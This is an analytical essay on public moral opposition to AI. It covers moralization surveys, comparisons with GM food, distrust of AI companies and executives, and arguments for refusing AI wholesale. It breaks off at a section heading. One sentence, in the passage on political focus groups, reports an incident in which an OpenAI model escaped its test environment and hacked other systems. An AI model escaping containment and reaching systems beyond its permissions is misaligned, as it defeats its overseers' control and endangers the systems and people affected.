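Some people wouldn't want the AI coffee maker even if it were cheap, private and good at making coffee, because they think using AI is wrong. Moralization means coming to see something as right or wrong in itself, rather than judging it by its benefits and drawbacks. A man who gave up meat for his heart may eat it again if his doctor changes her advice, but that advice won't sway a man who thinks killing animals is wrong. This kind of objection to AI would remain even if every harm were removed, which is one sign of wholesale rejection.

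Many moral objections depend on consequences. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a representative German study, defines a moral conviction as a belief that something is "fundamentally right or wrong". Moral absolutism is the narrower belief that some actions are wrong whatever their consequences. A woman who opposes AI because she expects it to make poor people poorer has a moral conviction, but good evidence that it was making them richer ought to change her mind. A survey that measures only absolutism will not count objections like hers.

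Psychologists look for three signs of absolutism. Consequence insensitivity means opposing something even if it proved safe and beneficial. Quantity insensitivity means thinking a little of it is as wrong as a lot. Universalism means thinking it would be wrong even in a country where nobody objected to it.

### Genetically modified food

Researchers looked for these marks in opposition to genetically modified (GM) food before they looked for them in opposition to AI. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a summer 2013 survey of 859 Americans. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One was "I do not oppose this", and each of the others expressed one of the three marks. After excluding 56 people who contradicted themselves, the researchers counted 64% as opponents. Of those opponents,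 71% wanted a ban however great the benefits and however small the risks. The researchers called this group, which made up 46% of the whole sample, absolutists. They identified absolutists by the statement about risks and benefits, but the choice of statement hardly mattered, because 80% of participants gave the same answer to all three.

Participants answered the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72% opposed it absolutely. So absolute opposition is common for things that people strongly dislike, even when no new technology is involved.

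Later surveys found even higher proportions of absolutists. Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in three countries for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* and found that 93% of opponents in France and 87% in Germany were consequence-insensitive. In the United States, 53% of the public were absolutists and 12% were other opponents, according to the researchers' 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*. About four in five US opponents were therefore absolutists.

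Psychologists disagree about the emotion behind these answers. Scott and colleagues think it is disgust. In their study, absolutists rated their disgust at people eating GM food at 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for other opponents. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, reply that people often call something "disgusting" when they mean that they dislike it. They asked 130 students how various unpleasant events, such as standing near someone with body odour, made them feel, and weeks later asked them about new technologies. The more easily students were "creeped out", the more likely they were to want GM food restricted whatever its benefits, with a correlation of 0.25. How easily they were nauseated had almost no relation to that view, with a correlation of 0.03.

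A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people, so neither emotion explains much. But unease is a more plausible explanation of opposition to AI than nausea, because a machine that talks like a person can easily seem creepy, while legal software is unlikely to make anyone feel sick.

### How many people oppose AI on principle

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* applies the three marks to opposition to AI. A team led by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, which included Yoel Inbar from the GM food studies, asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, 6% to 44% of participants opposed it outright, and most of those opponents showed the three marks.

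Moral opponents were therefore a minority for every use. If "most" means more than half of the opponents, moral opponents made up between 22% and 44% of participants for the least popular use and between 3% and 6% for the most popular. All of these figures are below the 46% who were absolutely opposed to GM food in 2013.

If only 6% of a sample opposed the most popular use of AI, at most 6% can have opposed every use they were asked about. People can dislike a use without opposing it outright. Still, firm moral objection to every use of AI seems to be rare, even though worry about AI is common.

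Other polls also suggest that much of the public's opposition is conditional. The strictest answer offered in the Quinnipiac poll was that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. People who oppose AI absolutely would not need that condition, though some may have chosen the answer because there was no stricter one.

An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covers four uses of AI. Most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal work, but not for chatbots. Opponents of chatbots, the best-known kind of AI, may therefore be the most willing to consider evidence.

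### Moral language in the news

AI looks more like a moral issue in American headlines than in these surveys. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analysed the moral language in 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, taken from a large collection of American texts. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as headlines about GM food and vaccines. That is a high level, because the period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans argued bitterly about vaccines. They also found surges of moral language after the launches of ChatGPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

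However, headlines show how editors present a subject, which can differ from what readers think of it. A headline about whether it is wrong to let a chatbot write a eulogy uses moral language without condemning anybody. American coverage may also be unusual. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 English-language articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found that the North American stories tended to be cautious.

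The timing fits the jump in concern between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. Moralized coverage may have made readers more worried, or journalists and readers may both have been reacting to ChatGPT. The headline counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One attitude or several

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether people have a separate moral opinion of each use or one opinion of AI that affects all their answers. They found that a single hidden attitude, which statisticians call a factor, described the answers best. The model behind this result is:

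x = λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer about one use, minus the average answer about that use. Her hidden attitude, η (eta), is the same for every use. The loading, λ (lambda), is how strongly answers about the use in question reflect the attitude. The remainder, ε (epsilon), includes chance and her particular opinion of that use.

Researchers can't observe η, but they can check the correlations the model predicts between answers about different uses. If all the scores are standardized and the leftover parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between answers about two uses equals the product of their loadings. The table shows the correlations that would result from invented loadings of 0.8 for art, 0.7 for companions, 0.6 for legal tools and 0.5 for chatbots.

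| | Companions | Legal tools | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Companions | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Legal tools | – | – | 0.30 |

The model has to account for six correlations with four loadings, so real answers can contradict it. If art and companions correlated at 0.80 while the other five correlations stayed the same, the general attitude couldn't be the only link between the two. Perhaps some people would object to both because they think machines shouldn't imitate human feeling.

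A single factor is compatible with opposition ranging widely between uses, from 6% to 44%, because x is the difference between each answer and the average for that use. For the same reason, the single factor doesn't conflict with the study of 100 uses by Eriksson and colleagues, which explained differences between the averages for different uses.

The hidden attitude is harder to identify. The mathematics would be the same if η were distrust of the companies that sell AI, or a belief that AI makes too many mistakes. η could also partly reflect how people answer surveys. Some people readily agree with strongly worded statements, and if a survey repeats the same statements for each use of AI, their answers will be correlated for that reason alone.

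Royzman and colleagues also asked their students about absolute restrictions on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research, and the answers again fitted a single factor. These three technologies have little in common except that people have seen them as new and risky. Some people who moralize AI may therefore moralize new technology in general, although 130 students are weak evidence about the public.

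People's opinions about different uses of AI may not come from one underlying attitude. Suppose a woman comes to hate AI art because a company copied her drawings, and this puts her off AI companions and then AI lawyers. Her opinions would be correlated because each influenced the next. Longoni and others found this kind of spillover in their experiments. Answers from one round of a survey can look much the same whether one attitude shapes all the opinions or each opinion influences the next.

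The choice of uses also matters, because art, companionship, legal advice and conversation are all things people usually get from other people. An attitude that shapes opinions of these uses might have little effect on opinions of weather forecasting or fraud detection, which large majorities of Americans accept. The single factor is therefore good evidence that people lean for or against a range of AI uses, but weaker evidence that this leaning is moral. It also doesn't show that people ignore the risks and benefits of each use.

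### Whether moral opponents use less AI

People sometimes state firm principles in surveys and then ignore them, so the last study tested behaviour. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited participants back from two of the earlier surveys, 75 and 573 days later, to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people.

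A 42% decrease in use may refer to the number of times people used AI or to the odds that they used it (the chance that they did divided by the chance that they didn't). The table shows what each interpretation would imply for someone one standard deviation above the average, given 100 chances to use AI.

| Uses by an average person | Uses if the number falls by 42% | Uses if the odds fall by 42% |
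| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 52 | 84 |
| 50 | 29 | 37 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |

For example, someone who uses AI half the time has odds of 1. Cutting those odds by 42% gives 0.58, which is a 37% chance (0.58 ÷ 1.58) of using AI. A 42% cut in the odds and a 42% cut in the chance have almost the same effect when AI use is rare, but when nearly everyone uses AI, the cut in the odds has a much smaller effect.

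The long delay makes the result more convincing. A person who has just said that AI is wrong may avoid it for the next ten minutes to look consistent, but that motive is unlikely to last 19 months. She also gives something up by avoiding AI, which suggests that she meant at least some of what she said in the survey.

The scores and the behaviour are only correlated, though, so something else could explain both. People who moralize AI may have less practice with it or may think it grades badly, and either would be a practical reason to do the work themselves. A strict absolutist would not use AI at all, but an average decrease of 42% could come from a few people who refuse completely or from many who are a little more reluctant.

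### Whether people accept the supposition

Researchers test for consequence insensitivity by asking people to suppose that something has great benefits and minor risks, but people may not be able to suppose this. If you asked parents whether they would let a toddler play on a perfectly safe motorway, many would say no because they would still picture the cars, not because they object to motorways on principle. Similarly, someone who thinks AI companions harm lonely people may call for a ban "no matter what" because she doesn't believe the harm could ever go away. Researchers would count her as an absolutist, although her objection depends entirely on harm.

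Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, make a similar criticism of the GM food study. They call its result "empty absolutism" because it is only hypothetical. In their analysis, perceived risk explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgements of GM food as disgust did. If absolutists didn't care about risk, they shouldn't become more hostile as they see more of it. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* also defends the simpler explanation that people oppose GM food because they consider it unsafe and of doubtful value.

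Scott and colleagues answer that people who know little about a technology often judge its risks by how they feel about it, so a person may think GM food is dangerous because she already finds it repellent. The correlation between perceived risk and opposition would then be partly a result of the opposition. This is plausible, but it means the correlation doesn't settle the matter for either side.

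Telling participants that something is safe can fail for the same reason as asking them to suppose it is. In some experiments, participants still found cloned meat disgusting after being told it was free of disease. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* objects that a verbal assurance may not break the association between unfamiliar meat and illness. By the same reasoning, a sentence in a questionnaire may do little to change what a person expects from an AI lawyer.

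Researchers can also test how absolute people are by trying to persuade them. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues had 355 online workers rate ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness among poor children. Of those who read the arguments before answering the moral questions, 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who answered the questions first. The researchers concluded that the arguments had no reliable effect. But if the two groups were about the same size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of four, so the pilot can't rule out a useful amount of persuasion. Inbar and colleagues later found that opposition did respond to arguments, specifically those that addressed the moral objection.

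Absolutists may also break their own rule. Scott and colleagues point out that many packaged foods in the United States contain GM maize or soya, so opponents probably eat GM food regularly, perhaps unknowingly.

Much of this criticism also applies to AI, because researchers looked for the same signs of moral conviction. Many Americans doubt that AI companions could ever be safe, and some of those counted as consequence-insensitive may have been expressing that doubt. Universalism doesn't help to identify them, because someone who thinks a product is harmful will expect it to do harm in any country, whatever the people there believe.

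Quantity insensitivity is harder to dismiss. Someone adding up harms should think that twice as much of a harmful thing is worse, yet most opponents of AI said the amount made no difference. Some of them may only have meant that they opposed both amounts. The early result for chatbots is also evidence against the criticism. If people never accepted the supposition, opponents of chatbots should have looked as absolute as opponents of AI art, and they didn't. The surveys probably overcount absolutists, but some opponents probably do hold absolute views.

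Some people may understand a hypothetical question about AI and still refuse to consider it. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing, discusses "taboo trade-offs", in which people reject a choice because they find the question itself repugnant. A widow might react this way if asked how accurate a chatbot imitation of her husband would have to be before she would accept it. Her refusal would be a real moral response, but it wouldn't show what she would think if a neighbour found comfort in such a chatbot.

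A better survey would vary the facts instead of asking people to assume them all away. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking whether autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, but acknowledges that its questions don't vary how well the weapons work or how many civilians they harm. For civilian AI, researchers could describe a legal tool, vary its stated error rate, ask whether participants believe the description, and see whether those who do are less opposed when the rate is lower. Anyone who believed that the tool was excellent and still wanted to ban it would be a much clearer case of an absolutist.

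### Reasons and rationalisations

Most people who moralized AI gave practical reasons for opposing it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues treat this as a sign that the moral reaction comes first. An earlier account of their research presents the single factor as support for the idea that moral intuitions guide later reasoning. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* summarises a similar theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which people usually judge right and wrong by a quick feeling and then look for arguments to support that judgment. If opposition to AI works this way, complaints about its water use or its errors are rationalisations, and answering them is unlikely to change people's minds.

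A person can have several sincere reasons at once, some practical and some of principle. A novelist might refuse to use a chatbot because she thinks a novel should be its author's own work, because chatbots invent facts, and because companies trained them on books without permission. If a new model stopped inventing facts, she would still refuse for the other two reasons, but that wouldn't mean accuracy had never mattered to her.

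Her answer to a survey could easily mislead researchers too. If an open question leaves room for only a sentence or two, she may give the reason that a stranger is most likely to accept. People are more likely to dispute "a novel should be its author's own work" than "it makes things up", so she would be giving the practical reason out of tact rather than self-deception.

Consequence insensitivity doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If the novelist sincerely says that she would oppose AI even if it were safe and beneficial, her practical reasons aren't necessary for her opposition, but they could still be real reasons and make it stronger. The delay in the behavioural study doesn't settle the question either, because it shows that people's moral scores came before the grading task, not that their moral feelings came before their practical beliefs.

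An experiment could test whether opponents' practical complaints are rationalisations or sincere reasons. Researchers could ask opponents to list all their reasons and rate how much each one matters, then present good evidence against one of them. If the reasons are rationalisations, opposition should stay about the same and people should give new reasons they hadn't listed. If people hold several sincere reasons, opposition should weaken roughly in proportion to how much the rebutted reason mattered to them, and any reasons they still give should be ones they had already listed. Neither the surveys nor the grading task tests this, so the claim that practical complaints are mostly rationalisation goes further than the evidence.

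Haidt's theory also applies to people who like AI. Someone who enjoys new gadgets may feel enthusiastic first and find the productivity figures later. A moral origin also doesn't make opposition unreasonable. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable, then asks whether it is in practice. A complaint can also be correct whatever prompted it. Someone who disliked AI from the start can still be right to warn a lawyer that a chatbot may invent court cases.

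## Distrust of AI companies as a reason to reject the technology

A lawyer might refuse to use a chatbot because she doubts its competence and thinks it might invent a court case. If she refuses because she doubts the intentions of the company behind it and thinks it might read her clients' secrets, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't change her mind. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes a similar distinction between performance (what a technology does) and purpose (why somebody developed it).

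Surveys often combine trust that AI works with trust that it will benefit people. In their study of metaphors, Cheng and colleagues asked whether AI would be accurate, whether it would have a positive effect on most people and whether it would be safe to use, then combined the answers into one trust score. Someone who answered 5, 1 and 3 on the five-point scale would get the same average as someone who answered 3 each time, even though the first person thinks AI is very accurate but won't benefit most people.

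If people doubt a company's intentions, a more competent product can worry them more. A woman who expects her employer to replace her with AI has less to fear from software that doesn't work. In the May survey behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), fewer people than in 2023 said AI was worse than humans at driving (down seven points), giving financial advice (six points) and giving medical advice (five points). Yet only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust hasn't simply fallen as AI has improved, but still few people trust businesses with it. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

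### Who people distrust

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who answered "none at all". Only 3% had a lot of trust. In November, Pew asked more broadly about tech company leaders, and 33% of respondents had confidence in them to act in the public's best interests, a smaller share than for any other group Pew asked about (Ludwig 2026, *Key finding*).

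People also distrust individual leaders in the industry. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) reports a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine of these leaders to act responsibly. A majority distrusted each of them, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* seems to describe the same poll as a survey of young people, so the figures may not hold for all adults. Few people know much about nine different executives, so many answers probably reflected opinions of the industry.

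Trust in government oversight could reassure people who distrust AI companies, but most Americans don't have it. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The table from Gottfried and colleagues shows how this has changed. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

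| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults % | Republicans % | Democrats % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US companies | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| US companies | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |
| The US government | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The US government | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |

The figure for companies held steady at 59% because changes among Republicans and Democrats offset each other. After Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, Republicans became more trusting of both companies and government, while Democrats became less trusting. Some of this distrust therefore depends on who is in power, and could change after another election even if AI does not.

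Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents, programs that act on their own, doing so. 52% were more worried about humans and 33% about agents. The humans could be criminals or foreign armies, so the question doesn't measure distrust of companies. But about half the public sees the greater danger in what people will do with AI, and making the software more obedient wouldn't remove it.

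Distrust of the industry's leaders also doesn't always lead people to reject AI. In the same poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Since 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 8% of adults, or about a quarter of the optimists, must be in both groups. The true share is probably higher. A few days later, Navigator Research found that 46% had a favourable view of AI, which would put the overlap at at least 20% of adults, though this combines two different polls.

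Distrust of AI companies and distrust of government seem to have opposite effects on support for restricting AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans that measured trust in AI companies, AI technologies and government separately. People who trusted the companies or the technology more were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both slowing AI development and banning some systems. Someone who trusts neither companies nor government therefore has a reason to want a ban and a reason to doubt that the government would run it properly, and may avoid AI personally without asking for a law.

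### AI scientists compared with other scientists

Some distrust of executives is normal because they sell a product. People usually rate scientists more favorably in surveys, but this is less true of AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general. It used national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which people rated scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 statements about credibility, prudence, lack of bias, correcting mistakes and benefit.

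The table shows average scores for some of the statements. A higher score is always more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people expect more of them.

| Statement about | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI minus general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 | −0.26 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 | −0.59 |
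| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 | −0.52 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 | −0.52 |
| Benefit to me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 | −0.54 |
| Cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 | −0.11 |
| Preventing fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 | −0.06 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to doubts about AI scientists' prudence, specifically the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scientists scored lowest on this in both 2024 and 2025. But in 2025 they trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness and personal benefit than on prudence, so a perceived lack of foresight is only part of the complaint. The gap in trustworthiness was also more than twice the gap in competence, so people evidently think AI scientists are competent but have more doubts about whether they should be doing this work.

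The gaps for cutting corners and fraud are small, so people probably don't think AI scientists are careless or dishonest. They may instead see them as clever strangers with different priorities. It isn't clear whom respondents had in mind, though, because "AI scientists" could mean university researchers or OpenAI employees. If most respondents pictured OpenAI, the survey partly measured distrust of companies.

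Opinions about AI scientists are less partisan than opinions about scientists in general. In 2025 liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, and rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher. Opinions about AI scientists didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, when many more Americans were starting to use AI.

### Whether the industry's own warnings caused the distrust

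In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that the public believed them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also warned that AI could wipe out many white-collar jobs. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public" with such comments, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Andrew Ng, founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, makes the same complaint in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, and thinks that leading companies exaggerate the danger to make their technology look powerful.

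Warnings like these could do damage by convincing people that AI is dangerous, or by making them think badly of a company that sells something it calls dangerous. The computer scientist Cal Newport is mainly concerned with the second effect. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames, and that it can't stop making them while less careful manufacturers exist. He argues that AI companies should stop at once if they believe their warnings, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich their shareholders.

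Newport leaves out a third possibility, that a company could sincerely fear the technology and keep working on it. Amodei argues, in Axios' summary, that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do. Ford could prevent fires in its truck by withdrawing it, but if one AI company stopped, its rivals might build the same system a few months later. This defence only works if the company is more careful than its rivals, though, and the public can't easily check that. The obvious response to a warning, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) puts it, is "Then why are you racing to build it?"

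Many people also suspect that AI companies' warnings are advertising. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), this came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many people took it for fear marketing or a public relations disaster, although prominent researchers had given similar estimates for years. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. That contrast could also suggest that the AI warnings are sincere, since an industry that wanted to reassure customers would presumably have played down its dangers too.

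The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the marketing theory very well either. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) describes Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman softening their predictions about jobs in June 2026, amid rumours that both companies would soon sell shares. If frightening predictions attract investors, that was an odd time to tone them down. But by then they may have worried more about customers and voters.

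Some experimental evidence suggests that warnings about AI frighten people. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants still worried much more about the immediate harms. In an experiment by Menon and Zhang, forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon didn't make people feel more urgency. ScienceBlog notes that the experiment didn't test whether the forecaster's credibility mattered.

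Distrust of AI companies may make a good deal of difference to how people judge arguments about AI. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a company that tests political messages, held focus groups in which liberal and conservative Americans heard arguments for AI safety rules. The first script cited warnings by Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The second script replaced those warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and it was much more persuasive. Focus groups are small, and the researchers changed other parts of the script too. Still, the result makes sense if most people distrust AI executives, because they can easily dismiss those executives' warnings but a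 real incident is evidence regardless of who reports it.

The timing of changes in opinion is only partly consistent with the warnings being a major cause:

- Trust in AI companies was falling before the best-known warnings. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reports figures from the publicity firm Edelman, which found that American trust in these companies fell from 50% to 35% in the five years to 2024.
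- In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Warnings of extinction continued while the figure was falling. The later rise fits the bleak comments about jobs in early 2026 better, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in the same year. But people may have been reacting to job losses they had seen or read about.
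- Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In Quinnipiac's poll later that month, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet the share expecting more harm than good in daily life was 53%, slightly lower than in March.

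Lichtenberg suggests that distrust helped Coxon's warning spread, rather than the warning causing the distrust. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, when few people were protesting about data centres. By September 2026, opposition to data centres was widespread and people were more willing to listen. Luck may also have helped Coxon's post, because people share what they see others sharing, so early attention can greatly affect how far a warning spreads.

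Comparisons between countries are ambiguous too. In a survey by the polling company Mandate, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* treats this divide as geographical, but it might also be linguistic, since most of the executives issue their warnings in English. The warnings probably increase fear of catastrophe, but they can't explain distrust that began before most of them and barely changed after the most famous one.

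### The case for refusing AI as a whole

People who refuse AI mean different things by it. sboots.ca's *Generative AI vegetarianism* (2026) describes a personal choice to avoid generative AI, much as a vegetarian avoids meat. Shah et al. (2026), in *Refusing Educational Technology*, want schools to accept refusal as a legitimate practice, but reject the view that educational technology is entirely harmful. Furze (2025), in *The Right to Resist*, uses AI and teaches others to use it, but defends academics who refuse. None of these positions requires anyone else to give AI up. Arguments for rejecting AI as a whole go further, and they depend a good deal on distrust of AI companies.

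**One industry profits from everything.** The argument from ownership runs roughly as follows:

1. The same few companies own and profit from the good and the bad uses of AI.
2. Anyone who uses or praises a good one gives those companies money, data or goodwill.
3. The companies use that support to do more harm than the good uses can make up for.
4. People should therefore refuse all of it.

Writing About Our Generation's *On Refusing AI* concedes that "AI" covers many technologies, but argues that most people know Silicon Valley's project in practice is to sell chatbots, low-grade machine-made content and the automation of jobs. According to Voices of VR, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument in their book *The AI Con*, that AI is a form of automation that consolidates power.

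The first premise is the weakest because it is false of some AI. A weather service that trains its own forecasting model with public money is outside the industry, and so is a university group that builds software to read old manuscripts. Rejecting these projects would not harm OpenAI and might leave the AI companies as the only organizations still building AI. Even where the first premise is true, whether the third is true depends on how the AI is used. Bowman (2026) makes this point in *Against Vibes Part 2* about electricity, which many critics say generative models waste. He argues that using electricity isn't harmful in itself and that many uses of it make people happy, so a critic has to look at what the electricity is for.

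In February 2026, a dispute arose over whether this argument applies to language models run on a user's own computer. The writer Cory Doctorow had mentioned that he checked his posts for typos with Ollama, a free program that runs such models, so he pays no AI company for this and sends none of them his writing. Hong (2026), in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*, agrees with him that people should reclaim language models from their owners instead of rejecting them. brennan.day's *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow* objects that Ollama is part of the same corrupted industry. The objection is fair about the origins of most popular models, which companies trained, but it doesn't apply to a model that a public body trained from scratch.

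Doctorow dismissed total refusal as "purity culture" and compared it to the Nazis' rejection of Einstein's physics (quoted in Hähnel, 2026, *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)*). The comparison is poor. Most critics of AI companies object to what the companies do, whereas the Nazis rejected the physics because of who Einstein was. A chatbot subscription also pays the company that owns the chatbot, while using the theory of relativity didn't make Einstein richer.

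One argument holds that critics should stop conceding that AI has good uses, because these concessions help the industry change the subject from the bad ones. Anthony Moser's essay "I Am An AI Hater", quoted in Go Make Things' *I'm an AI hater*, objects to the custom that critics first say they aren't entirely against AI and that it must be useful to someone. *On Refusing AI* gives an example of how defenders exploit this custom, by asking critics whether they hate spellcheck too.

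Defenders do change the subject like this, and critics don't have to mention AI's benefits every time they complain. But they can leave a benefit out without denying that it exists or giving it up. A critic can answer the spellcheck question with "no, and I was asking about chatbots in schools". hidde.blog's *Glorifying ignorance* agrees with Moser's reasons for hating AI but doesn't reject it entirely, because friends with disabilities use AI in ways that earlier technology didn't allow. Those friends would know that a critic who called AI useless was wrong.

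The practical argument for rejecting AI as a whole is that companies can survive the loss of one product or customer, so only a broad refusal will hurt them. NationofChange's *10 reasons to resist AI* (2026) argues that even slowing AI's spread could make the companies' investments backfire and force some of them to fold. In *Resisting GenAI in Education*, Emily (2025) describes a partial refusal that failed. Her school district blocked ChatGPT on pupils' devices, but her daughter's friends told her that students just switched to Microsoft's Copilot.

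The example supports a rule broader than a ban on one brand but much narrower than a ban on AI. A ban on all chatbots for written homework would have covered both products, and the school could have kept its spam filter. There is also little sign that people are refusing AI in general. Willison (2025) quotes the technology writer Anil Dash, who accepts almost every common criticism of AI but thinks scathing attacks have not slowed its adoption. Laws argues in *The Turn Against AI, and the People It Leaves Behind* that shaming conscientious people into giving up AI removes good uses but not bad ones, because people with bad intentions won't feel ashamed.

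Fast Company's *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution* (2025) warns that refusal reduces a problem of industrial power to a question of what each person buys. But some refusers aren't trying to change the industry. In *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*, a reply to Doctorow, the German critic tante says that people who avoid language models don't expect to get rid of OpenAI, but think using the models is wrong and want to live by their values. Showing that a boycott won't work doesn't answer their moral objection, though that objection gives people who don't share their values no reason to join them.

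Refusal can be more effective when the people refusing have a scarce skill. Prospect describes architects who argued that their profession should refuse to design American prisons, since good design matters little if the people inside shouldn't be there. The counterargument was that less humane architects would then do the work. That argument is weaker if nearly all architects refuse, unless the few who remain can do all the work. AI researchers are in a similar position, but one customer among hundreds of millions has far less influence.

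**Outsiders can't inspect the systems.** Axios notes that the big AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead. The precautionary argument is that if a technology could do serious harm and only its makers can examine it, they should have to show that it is safe, and everyone else is entitled to refuse it until they do. The 30% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety seem to reason this way.

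This argument is strong for the companies' most advanced models, which are the most secret. It doesn't apply to AI as a whole, because outsiders can check an AI weather forecast by waiting a day. The obvious remedy is to let outsiders inspect the systems. Bowman's ethical framework is less demanding than precaution, since he holds people responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee with information they could reasonably have. That seems right for an ordinary user, but a company that withholds the information has little reason to object when people assume the worst.

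Regulators would find it hard to act on a total rejection of AI, whatever the argument for it. A law against "AI" would have to define the term so broadly that it banned spam filters, or cover only some kinds of AI, in which case the objection was never to the technology as a whole. Regulators could more easily act on a demand to let independent experts test the most powerful models, or to stop companies from training on books without permission, because it would be clear whom to supervise and what to require. The public also seems more comfortable with specific demands. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. Conservatives in the Engagious groups were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that either would be enforced, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating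 the regulators?"

### Telling dislike of the technology from dislike of its owners

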